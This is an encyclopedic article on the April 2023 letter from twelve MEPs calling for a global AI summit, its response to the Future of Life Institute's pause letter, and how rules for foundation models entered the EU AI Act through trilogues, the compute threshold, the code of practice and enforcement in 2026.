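# The April 2023 letter from European Parliament members calling for a global summit on very powerful AI

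## The AI Act and the pause letter in spring 2023

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) published an open letter titled "A call to action on very powerful AI". All twelve were negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed the law two years earlier, and its text was still not final. The MEPs promised to add rules for the most capable general-purpose models. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Joe Biden, then US president, to convene a global summit on principles for governing such systems.

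The MEPs were responding to another open letter. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The MEPs shared some of its concerns but did not join the call for a halt. By then the EU institutions had been arguing for more than a year about what to do with AI that has no fixed purpose, and much of what the MEPs promised came out of that argument.

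### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The draft then goes to the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, and to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect. Neither can pass the AI Act alone, because the two decide "on an equal footing", according to the European Parliament's summary *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Each first settles its own position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in three-way talks, called trilogues, to work out a single text, which goes back to Parliament and the Council for approval.

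The Council had its position by December 2022. It noted in its press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) that trilogues could begin only once Parliament had a position too. In April 2023, the MEPs who signed the letter were still drafting Parliament's position. They could promise what they would put into it, but the governments would partly decide what remained after the trilogues.

In Parliament, a committee takes charge of each bill and appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's amendments and leads its side in the trilogues. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the bill for that group and negotiates over the draft. The AI Act had two rapporteurs because two committees shared it. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led for the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for the civil liberties committee. Three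 other committees also worked on it. An early Parliament briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists five shadow rapporteurs alongside Benifei alone, from the centre-right to the Left, so a negotiating team of a dozen is not unusual. Tudorache had also chaired Parliament's special committee on AI and sat on its delegation for relations with the United States, according to the OECD's profile *Dragoș Tudorache*. This may help explain the letter's transatlantic requests.

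### Duties that follow the use

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* of 21 April 2021 sorted "specific uses of AI" into four levels of risk. The Act would ban practices at the highest level, such as social scoring by governments. The next level, high risk, included scoring exams, robot-assisted surgery and checking travel documents at borders. Anyone selling a system for such a use would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security before it reached the market. According to Pingen's (2021) summary of the scheme, chatbots fell under limited risk, with minimal transparency duties, and spam filters fell under minimal risk, outside the rules. The Commission defended the scheme as proportionate in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, promising regulatory burdens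 only where a system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights.

The 2021 proposal depends on knowing what a system is for. A laboratory might train a language model and rent it to two firms, one that builds an app for writing recipes and another that builds a tool for reading job applications and ranking the candidates. The recipe firm would have to do little more than tell users they are dealing with a machine, while the recruitment firm would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. The laboratory, whose model does both jobs, would have almost no obligations because it never declared a high-risk purpose. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a policy brief for EU lawmakers, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) traced this to the definition of high risk by use and context, and to a further article that made such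 a developer responsible only if it significantly modified or adapted the system for a high-risk use.

The recruitment firm is then responsible for a model it cannot inspect. It usually has no access to the training data and does not know where the laboratory's own tests fell short. If the model has picked up a bias against women from its data, the ranking tool inherits it. Gebru and colleagues argued that only a change to the underlying model can address harms of this kind. This claim seems too strong here, since the firm could run matched applications through its tool and correct what it finds. But that would leave the underlying model unchanged, and every other customer of the laboratory would have to do the same work.

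Industry had the opposite concern, that if a laboratory had to meet high-risk requirements because someone might one day use its model to rank job applicants, a recipe app built on the same model would bear some of the cost. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, complained that broad rules for general-purpose systems defied "the logic of the risk-based approach". That was an accurate description of the 2021 design. The dispute was over whether the design still made sense once a single model could underlie thousands of products, and over who in the supply chain could reduce the risk.

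### The Council's position of December 2022

National governments had noticed the gap early. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, put the first article on general-purpose systems into its draft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The institute was therefore pressing the EU on these systems at least seven months before it published the pause letter. By the end of 2022 Slovenia's article had grown into a separate title of the bill.

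The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk way or build into a high-risk product. Two provisions greatly weakened this. Under the first, the Commission would have to adapt the requirements in a separate implementing act before they took effect, up to 18 months after the law entered into force. This would follow a consultation and an impact assessment, and the member states would "keep the final say" on the result. The second exempted any provider that had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. In the example, the laboratory could avoid the requirements by adding a sentence to its terms forbidding recruitment and every other high-risk use.

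The scope of this exemption is debatable. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A laboratory that sells access to its model to anyone nearly always has some reason to think so, and a strict regulator could have refused the exemption on that ground. Gebru and colleagues instead warned that the exclusion would leave smaller firms downstream with all the liability, and compared it to privacy notices, which few people read.

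The governments' ambassadors approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December. By January the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). Tudorache later said in an interview for Euronews' *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks* (2023) that ChatGPT "had not really surfaced as a phenomenon" when the Council settled its mandate. In May 2023 he told Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that the Council had thought it too early to regulate such models. That second remark was slightly unfair to the governments, which had agreed that general-purpose systems should carry duties but had put off deciding which ones.

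### Parliament in March 2023

Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. At the start of the year the two rapporteurs favoured adding systems that generate complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list, according to Conventus Law. This would have classified systems by their output, whatever their purpose, so even the recipe app might have qualified as high-risk if nobody checked its text. On 10 March Visser (2023) introduced an interview with Tudorache by saying that ChatGPT had brought AI into the public consciousness while talks in Parliament moved slowly. Tudorache was still explaining how he wanted to define AI, nearly two years after the Commission's proposal.

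Four days later the rapporteurs proposed a more ambitious plan, which Meyer (2023) described in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI*. Providers of general-purpose AI would have to undergo external audits of performance, predictability, safety and even interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a system produces its output. They would also have to look for bias in their training data and document the risks they could not remove. A company that substantially modified such a system would take on the same duties. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on the same day, 14 March. The plan came more than a week before the date on the pause letter and a month before the MEPs' letter, so neither letter can have prompted Parliament's wish to regulate these models.

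The definitions changed again after the MEPs' letter. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* reproduces the definitions that Parliament reached later in 2023, where the rapporteurs' March definition of one term became the definition of another.

| Term | Whose text | What falls under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI system | Council, December 2022 | A system whose provider intends it for generally applicable functions, such as translation, speech recognition or answering questions |
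| General-purpose AI system | Rapporteurs, March 2023 | A system "trained on broad data at scale", with general output, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks |
| Foundation model | Parliament, later in 2023 | Almost word for word the rapporteurs' March definition, now for a model instead of a system |
| General-purpose AI system | Parliament, later in 2023 | A system that people can use in, and adapt to, many applications for which nobody specifically designed it |

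A model is the trained component, such as GPT-4, and a system is the product around it, such as ChatGPT. The MEPs' letter uses "foundation model". Negotiators later switched to "general-purpose AI model", which the Council of the EU (2023) preferred in a note because it considered the term neutral between technologies. The final Act keeps that term for a model that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

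### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023. When the press covered it a week later, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May, the letter had 27,565 signatories.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released eight days earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing models could continue.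 The letter did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, though the Institute elsewhere suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy.

A later paragraph attracted less notice. There the signatories asked developers to work with policymakers on a list of institutions that would outlast any pause:

- new regulatory authorities for AI, and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power;
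- watermarking, to help tell real material from synthetic, and a system of auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

Much of this list was familiar in Brussels. The Commission's proposal already provided for national supervisory authorities and a European AI board, the Commission was working on liability separately, and the rapporteurs had just proposed external audits. Neither tracking computing power nor the pause itself had an obvious counterpart. The AI Act deals with systems on their way to the market or already in use, and the Council's version expressly excluded research and development, so MEPs would probably have needed a different law to ban a training run.

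### The experts and the last weeks before the letter

SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that the MEPs' letter followed an appeal to widen the EU's rules by "prominent AI experts", whom it did not name. These experts had written or signed the brief by Gebru and colleagues, which came out by 13 April. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of large technology firms, led the brief together with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and co-authors from Mozilla, the AI company Hugging Face and Yale. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* counted 57 further signatories, including individuals and institutions.

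The brief and the pause letter came from different camps, but people who disagreed about a pause could agree that the original developer should carry duties. Gebru had publicly attacked the letter as sensationalist, even though its first footnote cites a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. Myers West told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that discussion of the brief had started before ChatGPT's launch. Olle Häggström, Raja Chatila, Nicolas Miailhe and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signed both documents. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and several researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI also signed the brief, and both organisations are best known for work on severe risks from advanced systems.

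They wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI broadly, not just chatbots, and thought the Council's definition was a good model. They wanted duties to begin during development, when a company chooses its data and design, and said no disclaimer should remove those duties. They also warned against writing particular benchmarks into law while researchers still disagreed about how to test such models.

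On 13 April, four days before the MEPs' letter appeared, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium and planned to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. The lead committees had planned to vote by the end of March, and the full Parliament between 17 and 20 April, but the committee vote slipped to 26 April. On 19 April, a political meeting that was due to finalise the agreement became a technical discussion of general-purpose AI, and Euractiv's *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023) reported another postponement. By the end of the month the committees were aiming for 11 May, according to Amnesty International's *European Union must protect human rights in upcoming AI Act vote*. The twelve MEPs were therefore still negotiating the rules for foundation models when they made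 their public promise about them.

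## What the twelve MEPs wrote and how it was received

The letter is roughly 600 words long. Its full title, "A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament", is slightly misleading, because twelve of Parliament's 705 members signed the letter as individuals and Parliament as a whole took no decision on it. The signatories gave their reasons in six short paragraphs, then made one promise and four sets of requests to others.

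### Why the high-risk rules were not enough

The MEPs, policy-makers themselves, opened by admitting that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than "policy-makers around the world have anticipated". They then described the AI Act as a possible blueprint for laws elsewhere. If they were right, other countries might copy the Act's gaps along with its rules.

Their main argument was that the Act, "meant to cover specific high-risk use-cases of AI", was too narrow given the spread of systems that generate complex content. They wanted a "complementary" set of rules on how companies build and release powerful general-purpose systems. In the earlier example of a laboratory that rents one model to a recipe firm and a recruitment firm, the laboratory would get duties of its own, whatever its customers did with the model, and the recruitment firm would keep its existing duties.

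The MEPs wanted the new rules to cover development as well as deployment. The Commission had already proposed requirements for developing high-risk systems, including requirements for their training data. The MEPs also wanted rules for developing powerful general-purpose systems, as Gebru and colleagues had urged in their brief days earlier. Such rules could apply to a laboratory's choices months before any customer used the model for a high-risk purpose.

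The MEPs mentioned the speed of progress, the public's easy access to these systems and, if politicians did nothing, "more challenging future scenarios". They did not say what harm they expected, and did not mention biased hiring tools or disinformation. This made the letter easy to agree with but of little help in deciding which models need rules. A model that is risky because millions of people use it calls for different rules from one that is risky because of what it can do.

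### The promise on foundation models

The signatories said they were "determined to provide, within the framework of the AI Act," rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". This committed them to working through the bill already before them. A "complementary" set of rules could otherwise have meant a separate law, which would have taken years.

In about a page of text, the MEPs used the terms "General Purpose AI systems", "foundation models" and "very powerful artificial intelligence" without defining them. The terms do not cover the same things. A small model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks is a foundation model, but few people would call it very powerful. The MEPs promised rules for foundation models with the goal of steering very powerful AI, so a reader could expect duties for every foundation model or only for the most powerful ones. Limiting the duties to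 the most powerful models would require a threshold, and the MEPs offered no measure for setting one.

The MEPs also did not say what the rules would require, so almost any article on foundation models in the final Act would have fulfilled their promise as written, though keeping it still depended on the national governments. The rapporteurs' plan of 14 March, which included external audits, had been far more specific.

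### The summit and its agenda

The MEPs then asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene "a high-level global Summit on Artificial Intelligence" to agree on a preliminary set of principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They did not suggest a date or place, or say which governments would attend, whether companies would take part, or whether the principles would be binding.

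The MEPs asked the leaders of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum of senior EU and US officials set up in 2021, to agree on a preliminary agenda for the summit at their next meeting. The choice was practical because the EU and the US were already using the forum to look for a shared understanding of trustworthy AI, as the European Parliament's research service had noted in November 2021. But it also meant that EU and US officials would draft the agenda of a global meeting before any other country had a say.

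The MEPs added that involving the European Parliament and the US Congress was "critical for transposing governing principles into regulation". Von der Leyen and Biden could agree on principles, but neither could turn them into law without legislators. The MEPs' argument was correct, though they had an obvious interest in making it, since the TTC is a forum for executives. They did not say whether involvement meant attending the summit, helping to prepare it or only voting on whatever followed.

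### Governments and laboratories

In the next paragraph of the letter, the MEPs called on democratic countries to reflect on systems of "governance, oversight, co-creation, and support" for the development of very powerful AI. They invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to pursue that development with restraint and responsibility. The MEPs did not ask any democratic government to slow development, although an American company had just released GPT-4.

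The MEPs asked for a global summit and set no political conditions for attendance, such as being a democracy. They also did not say that China or any other non-democratic country should be invited.

They named no country in the appeal for restraint, though they may have had China in mind. A week before the letter, China's cyberspace regulator had published draft measures that would make firms submit security assessments before offering generative AI to the public, Reuters reported in *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (Inquirer, 2023). But those measures concerned product launches, and a government can check products strictly while pursuing more powerful models as fast as it can.

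Lastly, the MEPs asked companies and AI laboratories to make their models safer and to be much more open with regulators. They also asked for "an ever-increasing sense of responsibility", which nobody could measure. The strongest part comes at the end, where they told laboratories to make sure that they "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building. A letter cannot impose duties, but the MEPs could have named a deadline or a document for the laboratories to publish.

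### Who signed

The signatories came from five of Parliament's seven political groups.

| Political group | Rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs | Rapporteur for another committee's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European People's Party (EPP), centre-right | Deirdre Clune and Axel Voss, shadow rapporteurs | Eva Maydell, industry committee |
| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, shadow rapporteurs | Marcel Kolaja, culture committee |
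| Socialists and Democrats (S&D), centre-left | Brando Benifei, co-rapporteur; Petar Vitanov, shadow rapporteur | None |
| Renew Europe, liberal | Dragoș Tudorache, co-rapporteur; Svenja Hahn, shadow rapporteur | None |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), right-wing | Kosma Złotowski and Rob Rooken, shadow rapporteurs | None |

Voss also drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, according to the European Parliament's file on the bill. So the signatories included the lead member from each of the two lead committees and the three committees formally associated with them.

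Most groups had two shadow rapporteurs because two committees shared the bill. The ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics* records that Złotowski followed the bill for the group in the internal market committee and Rooken in the civil liberties committee. S&D and Renew each had one shadow rapporteur because each already had a rapporteur. A June 2023 European Parliament briefing lists two negotiators for every group, fourteen in all, and ten of them had signed the letter.

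The four who had not signed were Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison of Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, and Cornelia Ernst and Kateřina Konečná of The Left. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the shadow rapporteurs "of the other political groups" had signed, without mentioning these four exceptions. Konečná had followed the file for her group since at least November 2021.

Their later votes do little to explain why they did not sign. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists Lacapelle in favour and both members of The Left against when the two lead committees voted on Parliament's position on 11 May. Madison is not on the list. Ten of the twelve signatories voted, all in favour. But the committees were voting on the whole position, so a vote either way did not amount to a view on foundation models or a summit. The votes also cannot show whether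 anyone had invited the four to sign.

The promised addition on foundation models had a good chance of surviving inside Parliament despite the missing signatures, because both rapporteurs and the negotiators of groups from the Greens to the ECR had publicly committed to it.

### The answer to the pause letter

The MEPs wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They did not specify which concerns or statements they meant. They said they agreed with the pause letter's "core message", which they described as "the need for significant political attention".

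The MEPs took no position on the proposed pause. They mentioned it once, as a call for a moratorium on "the development of powerful artificial intelligence". This was a loose description, since the Future of Life Institute wanted to halt only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Parliament's negotiators had already rejected a moratorium, but the MEPs did not repeat that rejection in their letter.

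When Tudorache posted the letter on social media the same day, he described the institute's call for a pause as "unnecessarily alarmist", which was blunter than the letter's description of only some of the institute's statements as alarmist. Pegah Maham, who worked on AI at a Berlin think tank, appears to have paraphrased the rest of his post ten days later in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, a public discussion with Max Tegmark, the institute's president. In her version, AI was moving very fast and politicians had to move too, and the call for a pause, though alarmist, was "another signal" that the issue needed political attention. TNW, a technology news site, attributed the phrase "unnecessarily alarmist" to all the MEPs, although the other eleven had not endorsed it.

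"Political attention" is much too weak a summary of the pause letter, because a government could have given AI a great deal of attention without taking any of the steps the institute had demanded. These were a halt, by government order if necessary, and new regulators, audits and liability rules.

The MEPs' summary is closer to what Tegmark said afterwards. He told Reuters that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". In the discussion with Maham, he summed up his case by saying that the AI sector should become more like biotechnology, where a company cannot launch a vaccine before someone has tested and approved it. Governments were to write the safety requirements during the pause. On this account, the pause was mainly meant to give governments time to regulate, and the MEPs were proposing that they regulate without that extra time.

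Tegmark had good reason to be gracious to the lawmakers who were about to write the rules, so his remarks in April are weaker evidence of the institute's aims than the pause letter it published in March. But that letter did contain a whole paragraph on regulation, and the MEPs picked out this part because they could use it and called it the core.

### Tegmark on alarmism

Tegmark told Reuters he was "delighted" by the MEPs' letter and praised them for taking the lead on regulation. In response to the charge of alarmism, he said the MEPs could think "whatever they want" as long as they did the right thing.

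He gave a fuller answer when Maham asked him about the pause letter's most controversial passage, on non-human minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us". He said that people who do not build the technology tend to think such a future is distant, and recalled a famous physicist who dismissed nuclear energy as moonshine the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. He also cited a survey in which roughly half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. He argued that if half the engineers who built an aircraft gave it a 10% chance of crashing, the passengers would want to talk about it before boarding. He said he feared what would come soon after GPT-4, not GPT-4 itself.

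The Szilard story shows that confident dismissals can be wrong, but many dismissed predictions have also turned out wrong. The aircraft comparison is the better argument, because a passenger can want an inspection without expecting a crash. But it supports inspection, and the MEPs had already promised rules. It does not show that a six-month pause in training runs, the part of the proposal Tudorache had attacked, would make the next model safer.

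Tegmark was also more precise than the MEPs about where to apply the rules. A laboratory needs data, researchers and computing power, and he favoured regulating computing power because he thought data was too easy to copy and a register of researchers too Orwellian. Few organisations can afford to train a model like GPT-4, and their data centres are hard to hide. A threshold based on computing power would have given the MEPs one way to define which systems were "very powerful".

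### Press and official reactions

Reuters sent out a short item first, in which Khushi wrote that legislators wanted political attention for powerful AI, "agreeing with" the pause letter, and that "the EU Parliament" had called for a summit. The signatories had agreed with much less than the whole pause letter, and Parliament had not called for anything, although the title of the MEPs' letter made that mistake easy to make.

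The longer Reuters report that Inquirer carried misquotes the MEPs as seeing the need for "significant political action", when they wrote "attention". SiliconANGLE had the right word on the day of publication, but Fox News was still repeating the wrong one on 23 April. The error is small, since in the next lines of the letter the MEPs write about "our actions and decisions" and warn against inaction. Still, "action" makes their position seem slightly closer to that of the institute, which had asked governments to do something specific.

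Reuters also merged the two appeals to governments, reporting that the MEPs had asked both democratic and non-democratic countries to reflect on governance and exercise restraint. The MEPs had asked only non-democratic countries for restraint. Menos Fios' *Deputados europeus querem cimeira para elaboração da futura lei sobre inteligência artificial*, which drew on the Spanish news agency EFE, kept the two appeals separate. Irish Examiner's *MEPs call for EU summit on fears over artificial intelligence* described the global summit as an EU one. Its opening line has the MEPs appealing to "EU leaders", though one of the two people they addressed was the president of the United States. Parliament's research service wrongly dated the letter to May 2023 in its June briefing.

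A more important omission from the longer Reuters report, which concentrated on the summit and the quarrel over alarmism, was the promise on foundation models. In the specialist press, MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) reported to subscribers, many of them lawyers and lobbyists, on the afternoon of 17 April that the MEPs intended to amend the AI Act to cover such models. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* led with the summit.

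TNW was critical, contrasting the MEPs' warning about political inaction with the nearly two years their own law had been in draft. In the meantime, France, Spain and Italy had opened investigations into ChatGPT over data privacy, and Italy had temporarily banned it. National authorities could do this under existing law while the MEPs were still discussing what the new law should cover.

A spokesperson for von der Leyen, one of the leaders the MEPs had addressed, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Biden administration was already asking the public for comments on ways to hold AI systems accountable when the letter came out.

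In May, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, made a proposal similar to the MEPs' request, urging the EU and the US in Project Syndicate to agree on a common framework for regulating AI. He cited the pause letter and the vote on Parliament's position but not the MEPs' letter or its summit, so his article is not evidence that their appeal had found support. The MEPs intended to legislate in Europe while governments negotiated principles, but O thought the EU would have to pause its own AI legislation to reach a deal with the US. He wrote that Parliament's version of the Act amounted to "a de facto ban" on developing large language models in Europe.

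## The pledge to regulate foundation models, from 2023 to enforcement

The twelve signatories could not convene a summit themselves, but within weeks they wrote rules for foundation models into Parliament's version of the AI Act. The two lead committees approved the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, leaving the article on foundation models essentially unchanged.

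### What Parliament adopted

The new Article 28b put duties directly on the provider of a foundation model. According to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, the provider would have to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and during development. It would also have to check its data sources for bias, reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, register the model in an EU database, and give customers technical documentation and usable instructions. If the model generated text, images, audio or video, the provider would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data.

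In the earlier example, the laboratory would have had to check the model for bias against women before the recruitment firm used it. According to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, the model would count as high-risk only if someone integrated it directly into a high-risk system. The recipe app would therefore not have triggered the heavier requirements.

Much of this was already in the rapporteurs' plan of 14 March, so on 17 April the MEPs were promising rules that already existed in outline. The rapporteurs had wanted external audits, but the adopted text weakened this demand, mentioning independent experts only as one possible way of evaluating a model. The copyright summary looks like a later addition, since it has little to do with the safety aims of the March plan.

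The adopted text applied the promise to every foundation model, with no threshold, so a university releasing a modest language model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that developers could already draw on more than 150,000 open-source models, and that regulators would do better to manage the risks of use than to check each model like a product. His number overstates the problem, because many open models are variants of a few originals, but Parliament had made no attempt to separate the few most capable models from the rest.

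### The executives and the three governments

On 30 June more than 150 executives, including the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, published a letter opposing Parliament's text. They complained that it would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases" and impose disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad, investors would withdraw and Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. The executives wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the rest to an expert body that could adapt to new risks (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*).

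The executives had described the text correctly, since Parliament meant the duties to apply however a model was used. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI ethics, replied that without the Act, developers and deployers would bear the full burden of compliance, and that this was more likely to stifle innovation. Her reply addresses the total cost better than it addresses who can afford it. Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg, told Shin that large companies had "an armada of lawyers" while start-ups might decide not to build anything in Europe. That was the executives' best argument, but it was a stronger objection to a law without a threshold than to regulating models at all.

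Parliament had already voted, so any change had to come in the trilogues. In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the risk lay in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories.

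The plan followed the logic of the Commission's 2021 proposal and had the same weakness. The recruitment firm could learn of a bias from a model card, but the laboratory would not have to act on it. AI4People, an institute on AI ethics, called the plan "NON-regulation" in *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) and published a letter to the three leaders. It also accused the governments of representing "non-European interests", which is hard to reconcile with their wish to protect the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

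Tudorache gave a more useful argument against voluntary rules in a 2026 interview with young people, published by Burcă in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with*. He recalled that social media platforms had agreed to a voluntary code on terrorist propaganda and ten years later were still not doing enough. He was defending the Act as a whole, but the precedent closely fits the November proposal, which would also have relied on promises without penalties.

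### Two tiers and a threshold

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. The governments accepted binding duties for models, and Parliament accepted that the strictest duties would apply only to models with "systemic risk".

| Duty | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess and reduce risks | Every foundation model | Models with systemic risk |
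| Evaluate the model and secure it against attack | Every foundation model | Models with systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents | Not among the duties in Article 28b | Models with systemic risk |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Every foundation model | Every general-purpose model, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Disclose training material | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | Summary of all training content, and a copyright policy, for every general-purpose model |
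| Inform the authorities | Registration in an EU database | Notice to the Commission when a model meets the threshold |

The Act presumes systemic risk when the training of a model has taken more than 10^25 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. This is the kind of measure Tegmark had favoured. Anyone can estimate the figure for a language model from two numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

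Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, has roughly 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The smaller model would exceed the threshold with no added parameters if Meta trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

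The threshold counts the operations used to train a model, which is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, a laboratory can get the same abilities from fewer operations. The legislators allowed for this by making the threshold only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of users.

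If the laboratory's model falls below the threshold, the laboratory has to tell the recruitment firm what the model can do and where its limits lie. It has no general duty to reduce the risks, though Parliament would have imposed one. The recruitment firm is unlikely to become a provider itself by adapting the model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a customer as a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

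The Act now had rules specifically for such models, so the signatories had kept their promise as worded, but not all of them were satisfied. According to Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024), many in the centre-right EPP disliked the compromise, and Voss suggested ways for the Commission to fix its supposed weaknesses.

### The code of practice

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Act does not specify which risks a laboratory must test for or how. The legislators left that to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with almost a thousand participants. A company can sign the code to show that it complies, or find another way to meet the duties.

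In March 2025 Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to express "grave concern" about the drafts. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They gave the example of a provider whose model adopted extreme political positions or facilitated foreign interference in elections. The MEPs called it undemocratic to use a code to narrow what Parliament and the governments had agreed in law.

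They had a good case on procedure. On substance, the drafters faced a real difficulty, because a test for whether a model helps someone attack a computer network is far easier to describe than a test for whether it harms democracy. The final code of July 2025 was a compromise. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for further systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide whether a model poses them.

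*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules in the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order a recall.

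The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2026, did not change these powers. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety laws (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, dismissed the changes as mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. The delay has reversed the order that the MEPs had in mind in 2023, when they proposed rules for models as a complement to the high-risk rules. The laboratory in the example now has enforceable duties, while the recruitment firm can wait until the end of 2027.

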